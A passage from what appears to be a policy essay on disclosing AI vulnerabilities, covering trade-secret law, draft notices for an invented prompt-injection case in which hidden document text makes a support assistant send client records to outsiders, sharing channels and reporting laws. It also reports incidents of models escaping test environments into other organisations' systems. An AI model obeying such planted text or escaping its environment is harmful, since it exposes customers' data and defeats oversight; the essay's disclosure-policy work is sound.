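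Blond's main example comes from ordinary software. In 2008 three MIT students planned a talk on weaknesses in the fare cards of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority. The authority got a temporary order against them under a computer-crime law, but a court soon lifted it, finding that the law probably didn't cover a talk. Blond thinks a trade-secret claim could have succeeded, and that an injunction might have prevented other students from exploiting the same weaknesses in 2023. But the authority had 15 years to fix the cards, and an injunction would have left them just as weak while removing some of the pressure to replace them.

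Information about how to exploit a flaw can be a trade secret for some companies. In February 2026 a US court sentenced Peter Williams to 87 months in prison for selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. His employer, a defence contractor, earned money from keeping such tools secret because it sold them to the US government and its allies, whereas an AI developer does not sell the weaknesses in its own assistant.

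The best authority for the opposite answer is a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about test data that a pesticide maker had given the government. The court said that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the maker has not lost a trade secret, because sales fell when the product became less valuable to customers. The same reasoning would apply if a business stopped using the assistant after learning that it leaks records. However, the footnote concerned when the government must pay compensation, not when a company can sue a researcher.

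The Fourth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, cited *Monsanto* in rejecting claims by Risk Based Security, which sold access to a database of software vulnerabilities. The company claimed 75 trade secrets and pointed to its own sale price and to the database's share of its revenue, at least 90%. The court found that neither figure showed that the 75 items had value because they were secret. In *Broker Genius Inc. v. Zalta et al* (S.D.N.Y. 2017), a New York federal court refused to protect parts of a program that every user necessarily saw and had no duty to keep confidential. Hidden text that anyone with an account can discover is closer to those visible parts than to a formula kept in a safe, although most users will never find it.

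The disagreement is about whose profit counts. The federal definition refers to any other person who can obtain economic value from the information, which includes a data thief. The Fourth Circuit, however, described the value as what competitors could gain. On that reading, the mere existence of a weakness is unlikely to qualify for protection. Even on Blond's reading, the developer could act against an employee who sold the hidden text but could hardly act against the researcher who found it. A court would also weigh the public interest before granting an injunction, and the First Amendment makes US courts reluctant to stop publication in advance.

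The technical explanation of a weakness is easier to protect than the fact that the weakness exists. In 2015 the security company FireEye obtained an injunction against a researcher at the firm ERNW who had found flaws in its products. FireEye called this the only way to protect its trade secrets, according to LinuxSecurity's *FireEye’s Defense*. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2015) quotes a FireEye spokesman as saying that the researchers had also planned to publish source code and details of the product's design. If that is right, FireEye had a reasonable objection to publishing the code and design details, and removing them would have met it.

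### Commercial secrecy and security secrecy

A developer may want to hide a detail from rivals, from attackers or from both. Commercial secrecy protects what the developer spent money to create, such as a training method, and can last as long as the information gives it an advantage, even after the vulnerability is fixed. Security secrecy protects people who are still exposed, so the reason for it disappears once every affected system has a fix, and weakens earlier if attackers already know the method. A company that doesn't separate the two might keep an attack secret for years by calling it proprietary, or hide an embarrassing date by citing security.

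The pesticide law in *Monsanto* is a useful precedent. It opened data on a product's effects to the public but generally withheld manufacturing processes. It also withheld the identity of certain ingredients, unless disclosure was needed to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), the trade association that opposed early publication of vulnerabilities, wants disclosures to depend on the audience. *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025), from BSA, whose members include OpenAI, concerns a proposed standard for documenting AI models and datasets, not vulnerability reports. BSA would let regulators see the most, give companies that build on a model enough technical detail to configure it or judge its suitability, and give the public a plain overview. Companies could share sensitive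 details under NDAs or with regulators that have legal authority to keep them confidential. BSA treats details that could help attackers separately from trade secrets.

This arrangement makes sense for a vulnerability report, since the 30 businesses need instructions that most readers would not understand. But the public, which BSA describes as largely lacking technical expertise, also includes independent researchers and rival developers' engineers. A summary too vague for these experts to check would mainly protect the company.

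The table applies both kinds of secrecy to each field of a report.

| Field | Who needs it | What a rival gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Customers, authority, public | Little, unless the product is unreleased | A target |
| Effect | Everyone at risk | A sales argument | A reason to look |
| Conditions | Customers, authority, other developers | Little | A narrower search |
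| Success rate | Customers, authority | A comparison with its own product | An idea of how many tries to make |
| Mitigation | Customers need the steps; the authority may need the design | Possibly a design to copy | A way round it, if the design is included |
| Cause | Other developers, authority | Little from a general account, more from a detailed one | Ideas for variants |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | The authority, if its wording caused the problem | Some of the developer's work | Rules to get around |
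| Training data | Anyone who used the same contaminated data; people whose data leaked | Often a great deal | Sources to contaminate |
| Architecture | An expert examining a disputed cause | Often a great deal | The location of weak points |
| Attack text | Developers preparing a fix, testers | Little | A working attack |

The first four fields contain hardly any commercial secrets, because customers can see the product and a tester can measure how often the attack works. Security is a better reason than commercial secrecy to delay sharing some of them. For example, revealing that another model has the same weakness gives attackers a useful hint until the weakness is fixed, but is harmless afterward.

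Customers should get the attack success rate and the number of tests behind it. A claim like "stops most attacks" is too vague for them to judge the risk from repeated attempts, and a percentage alone can mislead. Sixteen successful attacks in 200 tests and two in 25 are both 8%, but the smaller test is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%.

The cause of a vulnerability is the hardest field in a report to separate into what others need to know and what should stay secret. Other developers can learn where to look from a statement such as "The model obeys text in a document and can reach client records while reading it", which reveals almost nothing confidential. An account of the training step that made the model obedient could save a rival months of work. Bieringer and colleagues regard this as a basic obstacle to reporting. A company can share a faulty piece of ordinary software code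 for others to inspect, but reproducing a fault in an AI system may require the model or its data, which the owner wants to keep confidential.

One proposal is for the company to identify the mechanism behind a flaw and demonstrate it on a public model with independent data. If a certain string makes one language model repeat sensitive training data, for example, others can test their own models for the same behaviour without seeing the first. This works only if the company has found the real cause, which may be hard or impossible. A company could instead train a substitute that imitates the faulty model, but the copy might leak intellectual property or training data. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a model gave a certain output without revealing the model, but they are still immature for this purpose.

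A developer can warn others about a hidden-text attack without revealing anything about its own model, because they can run the attack on theirs. Contaminated training data is harder to report without revealing trade secrets, because other companies may have used the same source and can check only if they know which one. The developer should name that source, even if doing so reveals part of its training data, but it can keep its other sources secret.

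### What companies leave out now

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports figures from Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, on 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. In these incidents, AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Companies had not fully revealed 92% of "core details" such as the model version, system prompt and reasoning settings. They fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents and the exact model and version in 12%. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

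Manifold benefits if companies look secretive, and its figures need careful reading. "Not fully revealed" includes partial disclosure, and a missing system prompt may be a reasonable omission. The 70 days include the time before a company noticed anything. All 59 incidents eventually became public, so we can't tell from them how many stayed hidden. Withholding the model version is still hard to excuse, because a version number is seldom a trade secret and without it a customer can't tell whether a warning applies. Bieringer and colleagues want exact version identifiers that users can see, so that a finder can report the right one.

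Some companies have published fuller accounts. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes how Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic named two of the three models, described the misconfiguration that had left test machines online, and reported that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were affected.

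OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that the company was developing a framework (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). A coalition of more than 120 organisations is drafting another, which would require participants to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). A company that withholds these records at first can release them later only if it has kept them.

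### Three versions of the invented report

The developer can write one full internal report and take three shorter ones from it. The versions may differ in detail, but none should leave its readers with a wrong idea of the danger. The authority gets this one on day 12, in confidence:

> A security researcher reported a vulnerability in version 4.2 of our support assistant on day 0, and we confirmed it on day 5. Hidden text in a document can make the assistant send client records to an outsider. The attack requires the records connector, which 30 of our 400 business customers use. We have found no theft in our logs, which cover the past 60 days. The attack succeeded in 120 of 200 tests before we installed a filter today, and in 16 of 200 afterwards. The model follows instructions in text that it should only read, and it can reach client records while reading. A redesign, due on day 75, will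 remove that access. The researcher says the attack also works on another developer's model, which we name in Annex A. Annex B describes the filter and the connector, and we have marked the trade secrets in it. We have left out the system prompt and training data because we do not believe either caused the problem, but your examiners may inspect them. We will show the attack text to staff who need to test it.

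The Cybersecurity Tech Accord worries that a government could leak or use what it receives. Leaving the attack text out of the first message partly addresses this worry, and an agency can still decide whether other organisations need a warning without having a working attack.

The 30 businesses get a shorter version on the same day:

> A document from outside your organisation can make the support assistant send your clients' records to a stranger. This can happen only while the records connector is on. We know of no theft so far. We installed a filter today, but it missed 16 of 200 attacks in our tests. We expect to remove the vulnerability in about nine weeks. Please switch the connector off in your settings until then. If you need to keep it on, tell us by day 14, stop the assistant from opening documents from strangers, and check its past messages for unfamiliar addresses. We will suspend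 the connector if we do not hear from you. You may tell your own clients what they need to know to protect themselves. Please keep the rest of this notice confidential until we publish an account, or until day 90 at the latest.

This version has no annexes, since a business doesn't need the filter's design to find a switch. If the second developer has also finished its fix by day 75, the public version can appear that day:

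> We have removed a vulnerability from our support assistant. Hidden text in a document could make version 4.2 send a business's client records to an outsider if the records connector was on. Thirty of our 400 business customers used the connector. A security researcher reported the problem on day 0. We confirmed it on day 5, and on day 12 we added a filter and warned the 30 customers. The attack worked in 120 of 200 tests before the filter and in 16 of 200 after it. The assistant can no longer reach client records while reading a stranger's document. We found no theft in our logs, which go back to 48 days before the report. We will withhold the attack text until day 105 for security reasons. We are also withholding the filter's design, which is a trade secret and still protects our other products.

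The dates show outsiders that customers were warned a week after confirmation. The sentence about logs should include their starting date because a theft before then could have left no trace in them. The last paragraph gives a separate reason for each omission, so readers can ask for the attack text on day 105 without arguing about the filter again.

The developer may also have to correct what it has published. ITPro reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its AI-assisted search of the test records had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. If the developer in the invented case found a stolen record after day 75, it would have to tell the affected business first, then correct what it told the authority and the public.

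## Sharing a report voluntarily with other developers, coordinators and government

The notice to the 30 businesses does not protect the second developer's customers. Only the researcher and the first developer appear to know that the attack works on both models, so one of them has to pass the report on to the second developer. Reports also need to be passed on when the fault is in a shared component. If the connector in the invented case used an open-source library, other products might have the same fault, and the developer would have no list of them.

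Companies that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, according to Longpre and colleagues, so the finder has to contact every affected company. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre's team where to report a flaw that involved several developers, and the answer was often to use several channels, each with its own form and expectations.

A company that wants to share a report voluntarily has three main routes:

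| Route | Who sees the report | Terms | Protection for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers | The company contacted, or the members of an industry group | Whatever the companies have agreed | Their contract, and in the US a 2015 law that covers some sharing between companies |
| Coordinator | The coordinator's staff and the suppliers they bring in | An embargo while suppliers prepare fixes | Neutral handling, but less certain legal protection |
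| Government | The agency, and anyone it informs within the limits the sender sets | Voluntary, with a label that limits further sharing | The same 2015 law, if the report meets its conditions |

### Sharing between developers

In 2023 Anthropic proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks they discover and ways to mitigate them. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* followed the model of coordinated disclosure in computer security and mentioned a pilot with other AI laboratories. It was a statement of intent with no deadlines, and Anthropic acknowledged that best practices were still unclear.

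The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, later drew up an agreement on similar lines. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may share three kinds of information:

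- vulnerabilities in advanced models, including safeguard bypasses, malicious inputs and poisoned training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and fixing their own systems. The limit matters because the members are rivals. A company that reveals a weakness doesn't want competitors to use it in their sales material, and competition authorities can be suspicious when rivals exchange confidential information. The Forum says it designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

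Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used their information-sharing agreement, but outsiders can't tell how much. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 they had shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of safeguard bypasses. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It did not give the number of reports or an example of a weakness that one member fixed because another had warned it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the Forum's channel heavily and the public to know how much it is used. The Forum could publish quarterly figures for the number of reports and the typical time to a fix without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

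It is unclear whether the invented attack would qualify. Hidden text is a malicious input, which the agreement covers, but the Forum says the exchange is narrowly aimed at serious risks to national security and public safety. The theft of client records from 30 businesses may not be serious enough. The published list of permitted uses also doesn't mention warning customers, so a sender should explicitly permit it.

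The agreement does not cover sharing with developers outside the Forum. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any of the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Forum plans to try sharing with other companies, starting with developers of advanced models. In the meantime, a developer can write to another developer's security team without a special agreement, as long as the report contains nothing that belongs to a customer.

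### Reporting through a coordinator

Writing directly to the affected suppliers works if the developer knows whom to contact and gets an answer. If not, a coordinator can find the suppliers and keep them to a common timetable. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988 and now uses a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where finders, suppliers and coordinators can discuss a case together.

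According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, the sender fills in a form, preferably while logged in, and receives a tracking number by email. The report is then "pending" until the coordinators decide whether to take it on, and they may ask questions first. The tracking number confirms that the report arrived, but not that anyone has contacted the second developer.

CERT/CC belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre sponsored by the US Department of War. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a note from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that such a centre must be independent and generally may not compete with private companies. That should reassure a developer reluctant to share technical details with a rival. But the institute must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, so anyone sending it a report should ask what the government could see.

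Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to reduce repeated form-filling. They compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, coordinators and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of required fields ranged from four on one OpenAI form to as many as 20 on the form of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A finder who sent the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would fill in at least 30 required fields (5 + 8 + 4 + 13), compared with six on FLARE-AI.

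The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies. Security researchers tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them. FLARE-AI is designed to meet both needs by classifying the flaw first and then showing only the relevant questions.

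The result is a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and send it on themselves, or have the same submission sent to the developers, coordinators and incident databases they choose. The researcher in the invented case could reach both developers and CERT/CC at once.

Selecting seven recipients is as easy as selecting two, but each added recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the report, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two recipients and 7% with seven. Incident databases are a poor choice before a fix because they exist to make information available. The researcher should first send the report only to those who can fix the weakness or coordinate the fix, and add the databases after day 75.

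Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI, which came out in July 2026, as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage with it. They want an independent organisation that, besides forwarding reports, would grade each bypass on a common scale, notify every affected developer at the same time and pay the finder from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how often bypasses occur and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

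A common severity grade would be useful because one developer can treat a bypass as critical while another barely reacts to it. CERT/CC knows how to run an embargo, but judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen takes different expertise, so the proposal would bring in specialists. The proposal is weaker on funding. If developers pay for the organisation, they should have no influence over individual grades.

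### Labels and advice for sharing with government

Before sending a report to an agency, the developer needs a way to say how far it may travel. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
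| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention and do not create a contract by themselves. A recipient who ignores one will probably lose the sender's trust but may not have broken any law. The labels are still useful because they let the sender answer in one word the most common question, whether the recipient may warn its own customers.

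CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) applies the protocol to AI. It encourages companies to report vulnerabilities and incidents to the agency voluntarily and early. CISA may remove identifying details, add context and share the result with industry, other agencies or foreign partners, within the limits of the label. The playbook's checklist covers the model's name and version, the outside systems the model could reach, the status of any mitigation, and the malicious prompt with the model's response. Companies don't have to complete every item. If a demonstration of the attack is not widely known, they should use CISA's web form instead of ordinary email.

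The playbook excludes what CISA calls AI safety, including risks to human life, health and property. It covers the attack in the invented case, which is a security matter, but probably not a bypass that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. The playbook tells people to handle safety risks through their own procedures, which is little help to a lone researcher whose report the developer has ignored.

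### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The main legal protection for voluntary sharing in the US comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often shorten it to CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency. The 2015 Act lets companies share certain information with the government and with each other for cybersecurity purposes, despite any other law that might forbid it. If they follow its rules:

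- nobody can successfully sue them for the sharing itself
- rivals can exchange the information without breaching antitrust law
- the information stays exempt from public-records requests
- sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection
- the government may not use the information in regulatory enforcement against them

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out most of these protections. They apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes the statutory definition of a security vulnerability, which covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A model's tendency to obey hidden text fits that definition fairly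 well, and the developer's filter should count as a defensive measure.

The 2015 Act less clearly covers reports of safeguard bypasses. It defines security controls as protection for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. A bypass that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen threatens none of these, so a developer should get legal advice before relying on the Act to share such a report.

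The 2015 Act also requires a sender to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act leaves existing contracts in force, so the developer is still bound by any confidentiality clause with its customers. Both rules are reasons to leave customer details out of the report.

The law is in force on 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025, revived it in November and let it lapse again at the end of January. A budget law renewed it retroactively on 3 February, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a stopgap budget most recently extended it, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the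 expiry date.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate has been deadlocked over its own version, and Rand Paul, a committee chairman, has held up a long renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns. If the law expires again, reports that companies sent while it was in force will stay protected, so a developer with a report ready on 10 December would have good reason to send it before the following week.

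### How Gold Eagle handles reports

The newest government channel is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury runs with CISA and the Department of War. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told the Treasury to set up a voluntary body to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check them, and help prioritise and distribute patches.

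Despite the order's title, Gold Eagle deals with weaknesses that AI finds in ordinary software. In the invented case, a human found a weakness in an AI system, and there is no patch to distribute. Gold Eagle would better suit a bug in an open-source library behind the connector.

According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle first checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. The law firm K&L Gates describes the same sequence, but Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that people report to VINCE, which refers the reports to Gold Eagle. The first version is more reliable because it follows CISA's August notice. Because the two law firms disagree about where a report goes first, a company should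 ask before it submits anything sensitive. CISA tells people with ordinary vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE.

Gold Eagle is useful for sorting reports and getting them to the right people, but it can't order a company to fix anything. Vulnerability disclosure expert Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse would provide real value if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). AI developers could use the same service for attacks that work on several models.

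She also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. In the invented case, a two-month wait would use up most of the time before the redesign. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that sells AI coding security, saw no need for the government to step in at all. He pointed out that Congress had already given the job of raising awareness to CISA, which has since lost staff and partnerships.

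Moussouris also objects that a single database of unpatched vulnerabilities is a much better target for spies than a thousand separate ones. In November an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. The bureau has no known connection with Gold Eagle, and it has not said whether the intruder took any data. Still, the break-in supports the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's warning about leaks from governments, and is another reason to leave the attack text out of a first submission.

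### What lawyers warn about

Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports one cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, said companies had few details about how the government would protect them. He thought they would be most reluctant to report vulnerabilities that had no fix yet, which include many weaknesses in AI models.

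The 2015 Act partly addresses this worry. Trade associations told Congress in July that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections, but K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a submission qualifies for them. CERT/CC is part of a university, so a report sent through its platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. Full protection may require using the government's designated process. A developer should therefore send its report to CISA through that process if it mainly wants legal certainty, and use CERT/CC if it mainly needs help reaching other suppliers.

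Even full protection covers only the act of sharing, so a business that lost its records could still sue over the weakness itself or a late warning. A dated report would help that business show what the developer knew and when. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of creating such evidence can discourage developers from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite them, suspect that this fear also explains why some reports of bypasses get no answer.

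Staying silent would do little to protect the developer, though, because the researcher's copy of the day 0 email shows when the developer learned of the problem. Records showing that it added a filter on day 12 and issued warnings promptly would probably help it in court, while a record of an ignored email would hurt it. Regulators are a more realistic risk, since an agency barred from using the report itself for enforcement could still investigate after a customer complains.

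The Frontier Model Forum raises the related concern that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. Governments can reduce this problem by keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, but a developer shouldn't be able to escape a duty to report by sharing the facts privately first.

Most of the lawyers' practical advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow. Steptoe recommends deciding in advance who may submit a report and when lawyers need to see it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also from Wiley Rein, suggests looking to the terms of participation for protection where the 2015 Act may not apply. A company that has already made these decisions can send a report within a day. Otherwise, it may still be waiting for approval when the redesign is finished.

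Finders have less protection than companies. The Department of Justice tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but K&L Gates notes that this is only a policy. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A researcher who wants to test the hidden text on the second developer's model should check that developer's safe harbour first.

### Sending the invented report to the second developer

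The first developer confirms the weakness on day 5 and should write to the second developer that day, after asking the researcher, who may already have contacted the second developer and may want credit. It doesn't need to wait until its own filter is ready, because the second developer can start building one at once.

Suppose, as before, that attackers make 100 attempts a week against the second developer's assistant, that 60% succeed without a filter and 8% with one, and that the filter takes a week to build. If the second developer hears about the attack on day 75 instead of day 5, the filter arrives ten weeks later, and its customers suffer about 10 × (60 − 8) = 520 more successful attacks.

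Telling the second developer also adds a chance of a leak, which would raise the number of attempts tenfold at both companies. If the attack leaked at once, it would cause about 1,860 extra successes by day 75:

- 1,080 in the week before either company has a filter
- 130 over the next nine weeks at the first developer, where most of the exposed businesses have switched off the connector
- 650 over the same nine weeks at the second developer, assuming that it doesn't warn its customers

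A 1% chance of a leak adds about 19 expected successful attacks, far fewer than the 520 that an early report prevents. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a leak exceeded 28%. A developer that distrusts its rival that much could send the description and withhold the attack text until the two security teams have spoken.

The first message could read:

> TLP:AMBER. Your model appears to be vulnerable to an attack in which hidden text in a document can make an assistant send data to an outsider. A security researcher reported it to us on day 0 and says it also works on your model. We confirmed it today on our own product, where it succeeded in 120 of 200 tests on an account filled with invented records. The attack works only if the assistant can access private data while it reads a stranger's document, so removing that access stops it. The attack text is in a separate encrypted file,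 marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. You may warn your customers, but please do not give them the text or name our company. We intend to publish a general account on day 75 if you also have a fix by then, and on day 90 at the latest. Please confirm receipt within three working days.

The message names no customers and doesn't say how many are exposed, since neither fact would help the second developer fix its model. Under TLP:AMBER, the second developer can tell its clients about the danger, but the stricter label requires it to keep the working text inside the company.

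If nobody replies within three working days, the first developer should telephone, then submit the report to CERT/CC through VINCE. It should keep trying to reach the second developer directly, because the case may stay pending for some time. If the fault is in a shared library, the first developer should involve CERT/CC and the library's maintainers from the start. Only the maintainers can fix the fault for everybody, and they may know of users that neither developer has heard of.

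## Meeting legal duties to report

So far the developer has warned its customers, an authority and the second developer mostly by choice. Several laws can require a report, but most do so only after an attack or serious harm.

### Which laws are in force

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. In New York, the governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The main change, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), was to postpone many obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The amendment did not postpone the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

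| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who must report | What starts the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | A national incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
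| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Providers of those systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most | The national market surveillance authority |
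| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
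| China, 2021 vulnerability rule | In force | Suppliers of network products | Discovering or being told of a vulnerability | 2 days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) |

"Frontier" and "systemic risk" both refer to the largest models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. California and New York both impose heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

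New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the two may start at different moments. California's runs from the discovery of the incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description of New York's as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. A developer that took three weeks to make that determination could report later in New York than in California.

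The state laws may also change again. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that they conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

### Why an unused vulnerability can escape

Of these laws, only China's makes the vulnerability itself the trigger. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
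- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the last item on the list, which concerns the model's own conduct, requires no harm. A safeguard bypass that reliably produces instructions for a chemical weapon is therefore not reportable in California until someone uses it to cause harm on that scale. New York's law will leave much the same gap, because the legislature rewrote it to match California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*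 (2026) attributes the change to the governor's complaint that the original bill was not specific enough.

California has one channel for reporting risks that have not yet caused harm. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The summaries cover what a company's models might do inside the company, so they would not normally include a weakness in a product used by 400 businesses.

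The EU's AI Act also bases its reporting duty on harm. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

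The code gives regulators some chance of hearing about a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. Companies that sign it promise to update the risk report they have given the AI Office if something materially undermines the report's reasoning. A bypass that defeats a model's main safeguards could do that. But each company judges this for itself, and a prompt injection that steals client records might have no bearing on the large-scale risks the report covers.

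The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering vulnerabilities, but it requires reporting only for those that are actively exploited. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Its preamble says that vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification.

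One reason to require reports only after an incident is that incidents are usually easier to recognise than serious vulnerabilities. Another is that regulators would struggle to read every report of a prompt injection. The narrower trigger also meets much of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's objection, since a government learns of an unpatched weakness only when at least one attacker already knows it. But the authorities cannot warn anyone before the first victim is harmed, which is a serious drawback when a weakness could contribute to 50 deaths.

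Such triggers also give companies a reason not to look for attacks. A developer that keeps few logs, or doesn't search them, is less likely to find reliable evidence of an attack and so less likely to have to report it.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI product

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. A product includes its "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance that the product needs to perform one of its functions and that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility.

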